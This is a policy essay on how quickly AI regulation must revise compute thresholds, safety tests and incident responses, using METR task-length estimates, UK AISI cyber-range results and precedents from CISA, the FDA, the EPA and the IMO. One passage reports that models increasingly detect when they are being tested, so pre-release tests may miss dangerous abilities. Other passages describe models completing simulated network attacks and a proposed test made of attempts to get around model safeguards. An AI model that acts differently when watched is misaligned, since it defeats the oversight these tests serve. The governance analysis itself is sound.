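Leading models now replace each other every two or three months. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a new model took the lead about every two months between April 2025 and February 2026, five in all. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR's estimate of the length of tasks the models could handle rose from about five hours to 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the estimate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that looked much too conservative. A regulator who had set a threshold in January on the advice of a well-informed forecaster would have had reason to reconsider it in the spring.

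The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The Decoder reported that the models had departed so sharply from earlier trends that reliable forecasting was becoming difficult.

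AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

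The result shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Less than eight months after AISI's hardest range was created, it was no obstacle to the best models. If a law had named The Last Ones as its test in April, all the leading models could probably have passed it by December. The result doesn't mean that anyone with a subscription could repeat it against a real company, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

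METR's own tasks allow a closer check of the drift calculation. Its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, three times the length it had estimated for Opus 4.5. With *k* = 3, the tasks should have stayed usable for 208 days at the 131-day doubling time, or 141 days at the 89-day one. METR published its first result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025 and added the warning about 16 hours 140 days later, on 8 May 2026, with its result for Mythos Preview. The close match with the faster rate is partly luck, since each estimate has a wide margin of error. Still, METR had doubled its number of long tasks in January, and by May the larger set was reaching its limit.

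### Three speeds

Some rules about AI can change more slowly than the models do. The speeds below are judgements based on the growth rates, the events of 2026 and the record in other fields.

| What changes | Suggested speed |
|---|---|
| Aims and general duties | Years |
| Thresholds and test methods | Months |
| Responses to incidents and newly found abilities | Days or weeks |

A general duty can last for years because it doesn't depend on a number that grows. A company's duty to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon makes as much sense for a model that can work for 100 hours as for one that can work for five. The FDA's quality regulation for medical devices, which told companies what procedures to have, lasted almost 30 years with few changes. The EU kept most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems when it postponed them in 2026, but the law was only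 two years old, so this is weak evidence that such duties last. Legislators will sometimes need to act sooner when a new kind of harm appears, as with the ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent.

If fourfold growth is tolerable, then by this calculation thresholds and test methods can go at most 18 months without an update when they are based on computing power, and about nine when they are based on task length. The cyber ranges and METR's tasks became outdated within five to eight months. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing AI governance arrangements every three or six months but does not test whether that would work. Three months looks better for test methods because, with a nine-month limit, it leaves six months to adopt a new test and let companies prepare, compared with only three under a six-month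 cycle.

Responses to incidents have to be quicker still, because attacks and new model releases can happen before a review is finished. If a response takes three months, the company may already have replaced the model that caused the problem. Some public bodies can react fast enough. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 2 December, the day after AISI published its result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That was advice, which is much easier to issue than an order. But binding instructions can also take effect within days when the general duty already exists, as with CISA's catalogue of software flaws.

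Xavier suggests deciding some responses in advance through "if-then" triggers. For example, a government could decide that if a model completes an unaided attack on a hardened network, its developer must restrict access until an independent reviewer has examined it. Officials would then only have to confirm that the condition had been met. The trigger would still need updating, since a network that counts as hardened today may not in a year.

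### Whether broader duties would need less updating

Legislators could try to avoid the problem by writing duties so broad that they rarely need revision. A duty to "take reasonable care to prevent your model from being used in cyberattacks" doesn't go out of date when a model beats a particular test. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further, arguing that existing general law on fraud, contracts and liability for harm can deal with most new technology. He thinks lawmakers who write rules for a specific technology have to guess how it will develop, and that large companies end up shaping the rules in their own favour.

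The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules take more effort to write than broad duties, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. They then take less effort to apply, because companies, regulators and courts don't have to work out the answer each time. Detailed rules are therefore worth the extra effort when the same question comes up often.

If a detailed test costs €4.5 million more to write than a broad duty and saves €90,000 of legal and expert argument in each case, it pays for itself after 50 cases. That means five cases a year if the test lasts ten years, but 50 if it lasts only one. Rapid change therefore strengthens the case for broad duties, especially for the most advanced models, which only a few companies make. For hiring software, where there are many more products and each raises similar questions, a detailed test could be worthwhile even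 if it lasted only a year.

Kaplow compares costs, though, and a broad duty doesn't remove the need for technical detail. The maker of a model still has to decide which attacks to test for and what result is good enough. If legislators don't specify these details, the regulator will do so through guidance or enforcement. Dickinson objects to a shift toward guidance and informal enforcement when slow rulemaking causes it, because they are less transparent and make regulators less accountable. The same objection applies when legislators choose broad wording on purpose.

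Guidance can also be slow. The FDA went nine years between cybersecurity guidances. The AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, but companies have spent years waiting for the standards that explain them. Leaving the detail to the courts would be even slower, because a court usually rules after the harm has happened. That may be acceptable when a chatbot defames someone, who can sue for compensation, but it is a poor way to establish which precautions against a biological weapon are reasonable.

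### What a faster compute threshold would still miss

The EU and California both use the amount of computing power used in training to identify the most advanced models. Regulators could keep such a threshold in step with the growth in computing power by changing it every year or so, but it would still not account for capability gains that don't come from training.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains from letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, particularly in mathematics, programming and science. AISI's chart, which The Decoder reproduced, plots progress through The Last Ones against the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes, up to 100 million.

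A model could take 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and fail to break into a test network with a small budget for each attempt but succeed with 100 times that budget. No threshold based on training compute could distinguish the two cases, because the training total is the same in both. The EU could lower the threshold to cover this model, but the lower threshold would also cover weaker models that took as much computing power to train and gain little from a larger budget. Xavier similarly concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

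Two trends also give regulators opposing reasons to change the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, including some whose models are well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exclude more of those models, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let a model below the threshold do what once took far more computing power. Faster revision would let a regulator choose a better compromise between covering weaker models and missing capable ones, but would not eliminate either error.

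A training threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total computing power before training begins, while testing a model's abilities takes time and requires a finished model. Bengio and colleagues also report that more computing power in training continues to improve models. The threshold therefore makes sense as a first filter for deciding which developers must notify a regulator and run tests. Stricter duties should depend more on the test results, and the regulator needs some way to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as the Commission has under the AI Act.

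### The costs of changing too often

If a company needs four months to prepare and run a safety test, and the regulator changes the test every three months, the company will never finish under the version it started with. Large developers can employ people to follow the changes, but small ones may give up, which would add to the advantage for big companies that worries Dickinson.

Frequent changes also make results harder to compare. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR could show how much of the apparent speed-up came from the revision because it ran 14 older models on the new tasks. If a regulator made a test harder without retesting older models, it could mistake lower scores for a sign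 that newer models were safer.

Evidence can also arrive more slowly than new models, which leaves regulators to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and it is much like Collingridge's. They also found that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability.

Even measuring a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR has no published estimate for some prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The results for the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from about five to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the figure "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)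 wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The range from five hours to 66 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's rate since 2023. A regulator who adjusted a threshold every three months to match the latest model's score would mostly be reacting to noise. The trend across many models is much more reliable than any one result, so it is a better basis for changing a threshold. For a single model, a regulator would do better to ask whether it can complete a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into Zero Energy. That was clear for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though nobody could say how many hours of human work its abilities corresponded to.

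When evidence arrives slowly, regulators have more reason to delay permanent requirements than temporary ones. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, which they could relax if better tests showed that the danger was small. A regulator could require similar safeguards within weeks, give the requirement an expiry date, and use the following months to find out whether the safeguards were necessary.

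## Which designs have been fast enough, and what they cost

Thresholds and test methods for AI need updating within about nine to 18 months, and incidents need a response within days or weeks. Most of the systems in the table take years. The last column shows the time from proposal to application where the dates exist.

| Instrument | Who decides | What starts a revision | If nobody objects | Typical interval or lag | Speed reached |
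|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue of software flaws | CISA | Evidence of attacks, plus a remedy | Agencies must make the repair | About 25 additions a month, usually with three weeks to comply | Days or weeks |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA approved | A planned product update | The manufacturer releases it once it passes the tests | No new FDA review, which would take about four months | Months or less, for one product |
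| Website certificate rules | Certificate issuers and browser makers | A member's proposal | Members must still vote | 17 months from first draft to first application | Months |
| EU code of practice for AI | Independent experts | A deadline in the AI Act | Companies choose whether to sign | Nine months for the first version | Months, but no revision yet |
| EU frequency list | Commission and member states | A standing mandate | The Commission must still adopt a decision | Two years between amendments | Years |
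| EU chemical classifications | Commission, after a scientific opinion | A proposal for one substance | The change takes effect | A batch every nine months, but about five years for titanium dioxide | Years |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Member states | A proposal based on expert assessments | The change binds every member | Three years for CFCs | Years |
| SOLAS amendments | IMO's safety committee | A proposal to the committee | The change takes effect on the next cycle date | 1½ to 5½ years after adoption | Years |
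| Harmonised standards | Standards bodies, then the Commission | A Commission request | The Commission must still cite the standard | Six years | Years |
| OSHA exposure limits | OSHA | OSHA's own choice | OSHA must still justify the limit | Nearly eight years for a typical OSHA standard | Years |

The four quickest systems all have limited force. CISA's catalogue binds only federal agencies, a change plan covers one company's product, the certificate rules depend on browser makers' market power, and companies can refuse to sign the code. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act came closest to a quick, binding rule for a whole industry, but it mostly changed dates.

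### How the designs compare

Rules that combine a fixed duty with a changeable list have the best record. CISA can add a flaw to its catalogue without revisiting who must act or what evidence is required. The speed still depends on how long it takes to decide on each entry. The EU's chemicals law also combines a fixed labelling duty with a changeable list, but each new entry needs a scientific opinion.

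Scheduling revisions mainly shortens the delay before they start, as the EU's frequency list shows. But the FCC left its broadband benchmark unchanged for nine years, even though it had to examine broadband deployment every year. Congress also told the EPA to keep its industry-by-industry pollution standards up to date, but Blais and Wagner checked 1,122 water standards and found that the agency had left more than 72% of them unrevised. It had also left about half of the comparable air standards unrevised. They could not measure whether pollution control had improved enough to justify revisions and assumed that it had, so some of the old standards may still be adequate. The water law tells the EPA to revise certain standards "from time to time", which gives a court little to enforce.

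Changes take effect sooner after adoption when only objections from enough governments can stop them, as the two SOLAS conventions show. But the fight over IMO's net-zero rules suggests that this design can also make adoption harder.

Standing expert bodies can study a problem before anyone formally proposes a revision, as the Montreal Protocol's panels did for ozone-damaging chemicals. But experts can still disagree. CEPT's specialists, for example, could not agree on further work on spectrum sharing. Experts can also get the science wrong, as the EU's committee did with titanium dioxide.

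Advance approval, as in the FDA's change plans, is quick for updates a company can describe beforehand, but it does not change the general rule.

Procedure may also affect the pace of rulemaking less than reformers expect. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 2002 study in which Stuart Shapiro compared matched American states that had different procedural hurdles. He found that party politics affected the pace and that the procedures did not.

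### Rules that schedule their own revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also had a way to gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they started with, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified. They discarded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it changed nothing substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules. The road safety agency, for example, published reports on how its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the reports to adjust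 a rule.

The search was informal, so the five are not a reliable count of every such programme. They are still useful examples:

- **Air quality.** Congress requires the EPA to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the limit. The EPA has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. But it changed its standard for airborne particles three times between 1980 and 2010, moving from all suspended particles to the smaller ones that studies had linked most strongly to illness.
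- **Aviation safety.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, while the FAA decides whether to make them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight. Across all forms of transport, the board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80%.
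- **Medicines.** The FDA collects reports of side effects after it approves a drug. McCray and colleagues call this a weak form of planned adaptation, partly because busy doctors have little reason to send in reports.
- **Human and animal nutrition.** Two programmes at the National Academies, an independent scientific institution, update recommended nutrients for people and for about 30 animal species. The panel on human nutrition used to review its figures roughly every five years, but it lost its core funding in 1995 and now has to find sponsors for each review.

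In all five programmes, the people who assess new evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule, which makes it harder for an agency to hide evidence that its own rule was a mistake. Nearly all the pressure for planned adaptation has come from outside the agencies. McCray and colleagues suggest that officials would rather spend a small budget on new rules and fear looking weak if they reverse themselves. Companies may prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and campaigners may fear losing what they have won if a rule is reopened. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, likewise blames competing priorities and pressure from firms for agencies' failure to revisit old cost estimates.

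### Orders and deadlines from Congress

An explicit order from Congress seems to make an agency act sooner. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee matched almost 350 laws from four decades with draft rules from the Department of the Interior (*How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, The Regulatory Review). The median time to a draft was just over a year when a law ordered the department to write a rule, and many years when a law gave it more discretion. In a study of several agencies, Yackee and Yackee (2019) also found that an agency was more likely to issue a rule when Congress required one.

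Part of the difference probably comes from when Congress chooses to give orders. It may do so when a problem is urgent or when officials already have a draft, and either would shorten the wait. But an order could also speed up an agency by exposing it to lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by a delay can sue to force an agency to write a required rule, whereas courts dismiss such a suit if Congress left the choice to the agency. Haeder and Yackee measured the time to the first draft under a new power, so their result doesn't show that an order would keep a rule up to date afterwards.

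The evidence that deadlines work is weaker than GAO's figures for OSHA suggest. Gersen's *Deadlines in administrative law* found that deadlines speed up federal agencies' actions only modestly. Agencies also miss many of them. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) reports that the EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act, and that a broader sample of federal rulemakings finished an average of 386 days after their deadlines. Some deadlines were never realistic. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told regulators to write more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 they had written 224.

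An agency that misses its deadline by a year may still finish sooner than it would have without one. It's hard to tell whether deadlines speed agencies up, because Congress doesn't set them at random. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws from 1995 to 2014, links deadlines to periods when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and agencies may move faster in those periods anyway. A deadline can also delay rules that don't have one, by drawing staff away from them.

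Wu suggests rewarding agencies that finish rules on time with lighter court review. This might work for an agency that is short of staff but wants to do what Congress asked. It would work badly for an agency that opposes the law, because the agency could quickly issue a weak rule that would be hard to challenge.

### Are faster decisions worse?

Drug approvals offer unusually good evidence on this question because a bad decision may show up later as a safety problem. In 1992, Congress introduced deadlines for the FDA's reviews of new drugs, which had had no time limits for the previous two decades. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to later be withdrawn or receive severe safety warnings or safety alerts.

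Applications that run up to the deadline may be the difficult ones, for drugs that were riskier all along. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but matching can't remove every hidden difference, and a related paper had already led to a dispute with FDA officials. Carpenter's team suspects that the rush cuts short the final discussions about warnings and labels. If so, a regulator could reduce the harm by allowing a short extension when it publishes the reason.

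Research on rulemaking suggests a similar trade-off. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2007 and 2010. They used the job titles of each rule's listed contacts to infer which types of staff, such as lawyers, economists and technical specialists, were closely involved. Rules took over 30% less time to finish for each additional type of staff involved. But a rule finished one standard deviation faster appeared over seven percentage points more likely to have some part struck down in court.

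The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Organizing Agencies to Promulgate Rules* (2018) describes an earlier version of the study covering more than 200 proposals and gives examples of how agencies divide the work. At the Federal Highway Administration, a specialist, a lawyer and an economist usually draft a rule together. At the FDA, one office writes the draft and consults others, then circulates it for approval. Staff who work together early can catch an objection before it forces a rewrite.

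The 30% figure probably overstates the time saved. Carrigan and Mills measured from when an agency sent its proposal to the White House, but a team does more of its work before that point. Pierce had the same objection to measuring from the proposal. The link with court defeats is only a correlation. Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, argues that agencies time their rules strategically, so an agency might rush the rules it expects opponents to attack. The finding is still a reason for caution, because an agency may have to start again if a quick rule loses in court.

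### The costs of speed, and some safeguards

Fast procedures often leave out the public, as CISA's directives and the certificate rules do. Gersen also found that agencies with deadlines more often used interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has answered public comments. *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that consultation gives agencies better information and more legitimacy. An agency facing an emergency can act first and take comments afterwards, provided it is willing to change the rule. A four-week comment period is such a small part of the time a planned revision takes that there is seldom a good reason to drop it.

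Frequent revision can also favour the companies a rule covers. By the time an agency reopens a pollution standard, firms have used the equipment for years and may know more about it than officials do, while campaigners have often turned to other issues. In a small sample of revised air standards, Blais and Wagner found that most changes were minor and that one exempted plants the old standard had covered. Separating the review of evidence from the decision, as in the five planned adaptation programmes, makes undue influence easier to spot. Publishing reasons also helps, especially if the regulator has to explain a decision to leave a rule unchanged.

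The law limits how much of the updating of technical rules legislators can hand over. A European delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, and the FDA's quality rule can't automatically adopt the next edition of an ISO standard. A regulator can usually respect these limits by adopting each new version itself, although that adds a step. Giving an outside body the final say would be faster but less accountable.

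Each change also costs companies money. IMO's four-year cycle lets shipowners plan their refits, but it makes delays longer. Heyes (1996), in *Towards an Efficiency Interpretation of Regulatory Implementation Lags*, argues that a longer lag can encourage an industry's own research, because a firm has less reason to look for improvements if the agency tightens its standards whenever pollution control improves. The same lag discourages outside inventors who hope to sell the industry better equipment. The argument is strongest for standards that follow the industry's best technology, and is a poor reason to keep a safety test that no longer detects danger.

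Mistakes may be the most serious drawback of fast designs, because many systems take longer to correct a rule than to adopt it. The EU took almost six years to remove its faulty titanium dioxide classification. Expiry dates are one safeguard. An urgent EU implementing act normally lapses after six months, so the Commission has to justify keeping it, and removing it doesn't require a court case. But an understaffed regulator could also let a useful rule lapse. Narrow rules, such as CISA's orders that each address one flaw, limit the damage a mistake does before it is corrected. Later review works only if somebody has the time and authority to act on the findings.

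### A worked design for AI

Suppose a law requires companies that offer advanced AI models to stop people from using them to break into computer networks. The law sets the penalties but does not describe the safety test. An expert body maintains the test, which consists of many attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and reviews it every three months because people keep finding new ways to do this. A separate regulator decides whether to adopt any changes.

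| Time from proposal | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The expert body finds that the test misses several new tricks and proposes adding them |
| 1 month | Public comments close |
| 2 months | The regulator adopts the new test and publishes its reasons |
| 5 months | The legislature's time to object runs out |
| 6 months | The new test applies |

If someone discovered a trick just after a review, the next review would be three months away, and the new test would apply six months after that. This nine-month delay just meets the limit for rules that tolerate fourfold growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If the expert body skipped one review, the delay would be a year, in which task length would grow almost sevenfold at METR's rate since 2023. The body should change the test only when it has a good reason, and a company that has already begun testing should be able to finish under the old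 version.

Some tricks need a response in less than nine months. If one worked against several companies' models, the regulator could order those companies to block it within a week or restrict access to the models. The order would expire after six months unless the regulator took comments and then confirmed it. An order made just after a review would have to be confirmed once, because it would otherwise expire three months before the regular test could include the trick.

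| Part of the design | Precedent | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty with changing details | CISA's catalogue | That it works as quickly for private companies |
| Scheduled review by experts | EU frequency list, EPA air standards | A three-month cycle for a complicated test |
| Effect unless the legislature objects | EU chemical classifications | Several contested changes a year |
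| Urgent orders that expire | EU urgent implementing acts, OSHA emergency standards | That courts would accept uncertain evidence about AI |

Courts often blocked OSHA's emergency standards, so the power to issue urgent orders would need a clear legal test. The three-month cycle is also much faster than the reviews of pollution limits or radio frequencies. McCray and colleagues mention a closer precedent, the committee that regularly reviews the US Federal Reserve's main interest rate. However, that committee sets a number and doesn't have to invent a new way to measure it each time.

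The six-month timetable would be tight in the EU. A delegated act under the AI Act would probably take about six months after national experts approved it, so the new test would apply a month late even if they approved it as soon as comments closed. In the United States, ordinary notice and comment would often be too slow. Congress could let the regulator adopt new tests by publishing a notice, as the FDA does when it recognises standards. But the FDA's recognised standards are voluntary, and companies would have a stronger case for demanding a fuller procedure if the test were compulsory.

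The hardest part to copy from older systems is the staff. The expert body would need people who can get around the newest models' safeguards, along with enough computing power and access to those models before release. Britain has built a team with similar skills at its AI Security Institute, but the institute's warnings are only advice. The European Commission can fine AI companies, but it hasn't yet had to revise a compulsory safety test every few months.

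If five companies each released five advanced models a year, and one team needed two weeks to test each model, testing would take that team 50 weeks. The expert body would need a second team to develop new tests. It should also protect that team's time, since product reviews often draw FDA staff away from writing guidance. An AI regulator that charged companies for testing could avoid this by reserving part of the fees for revising the tests.
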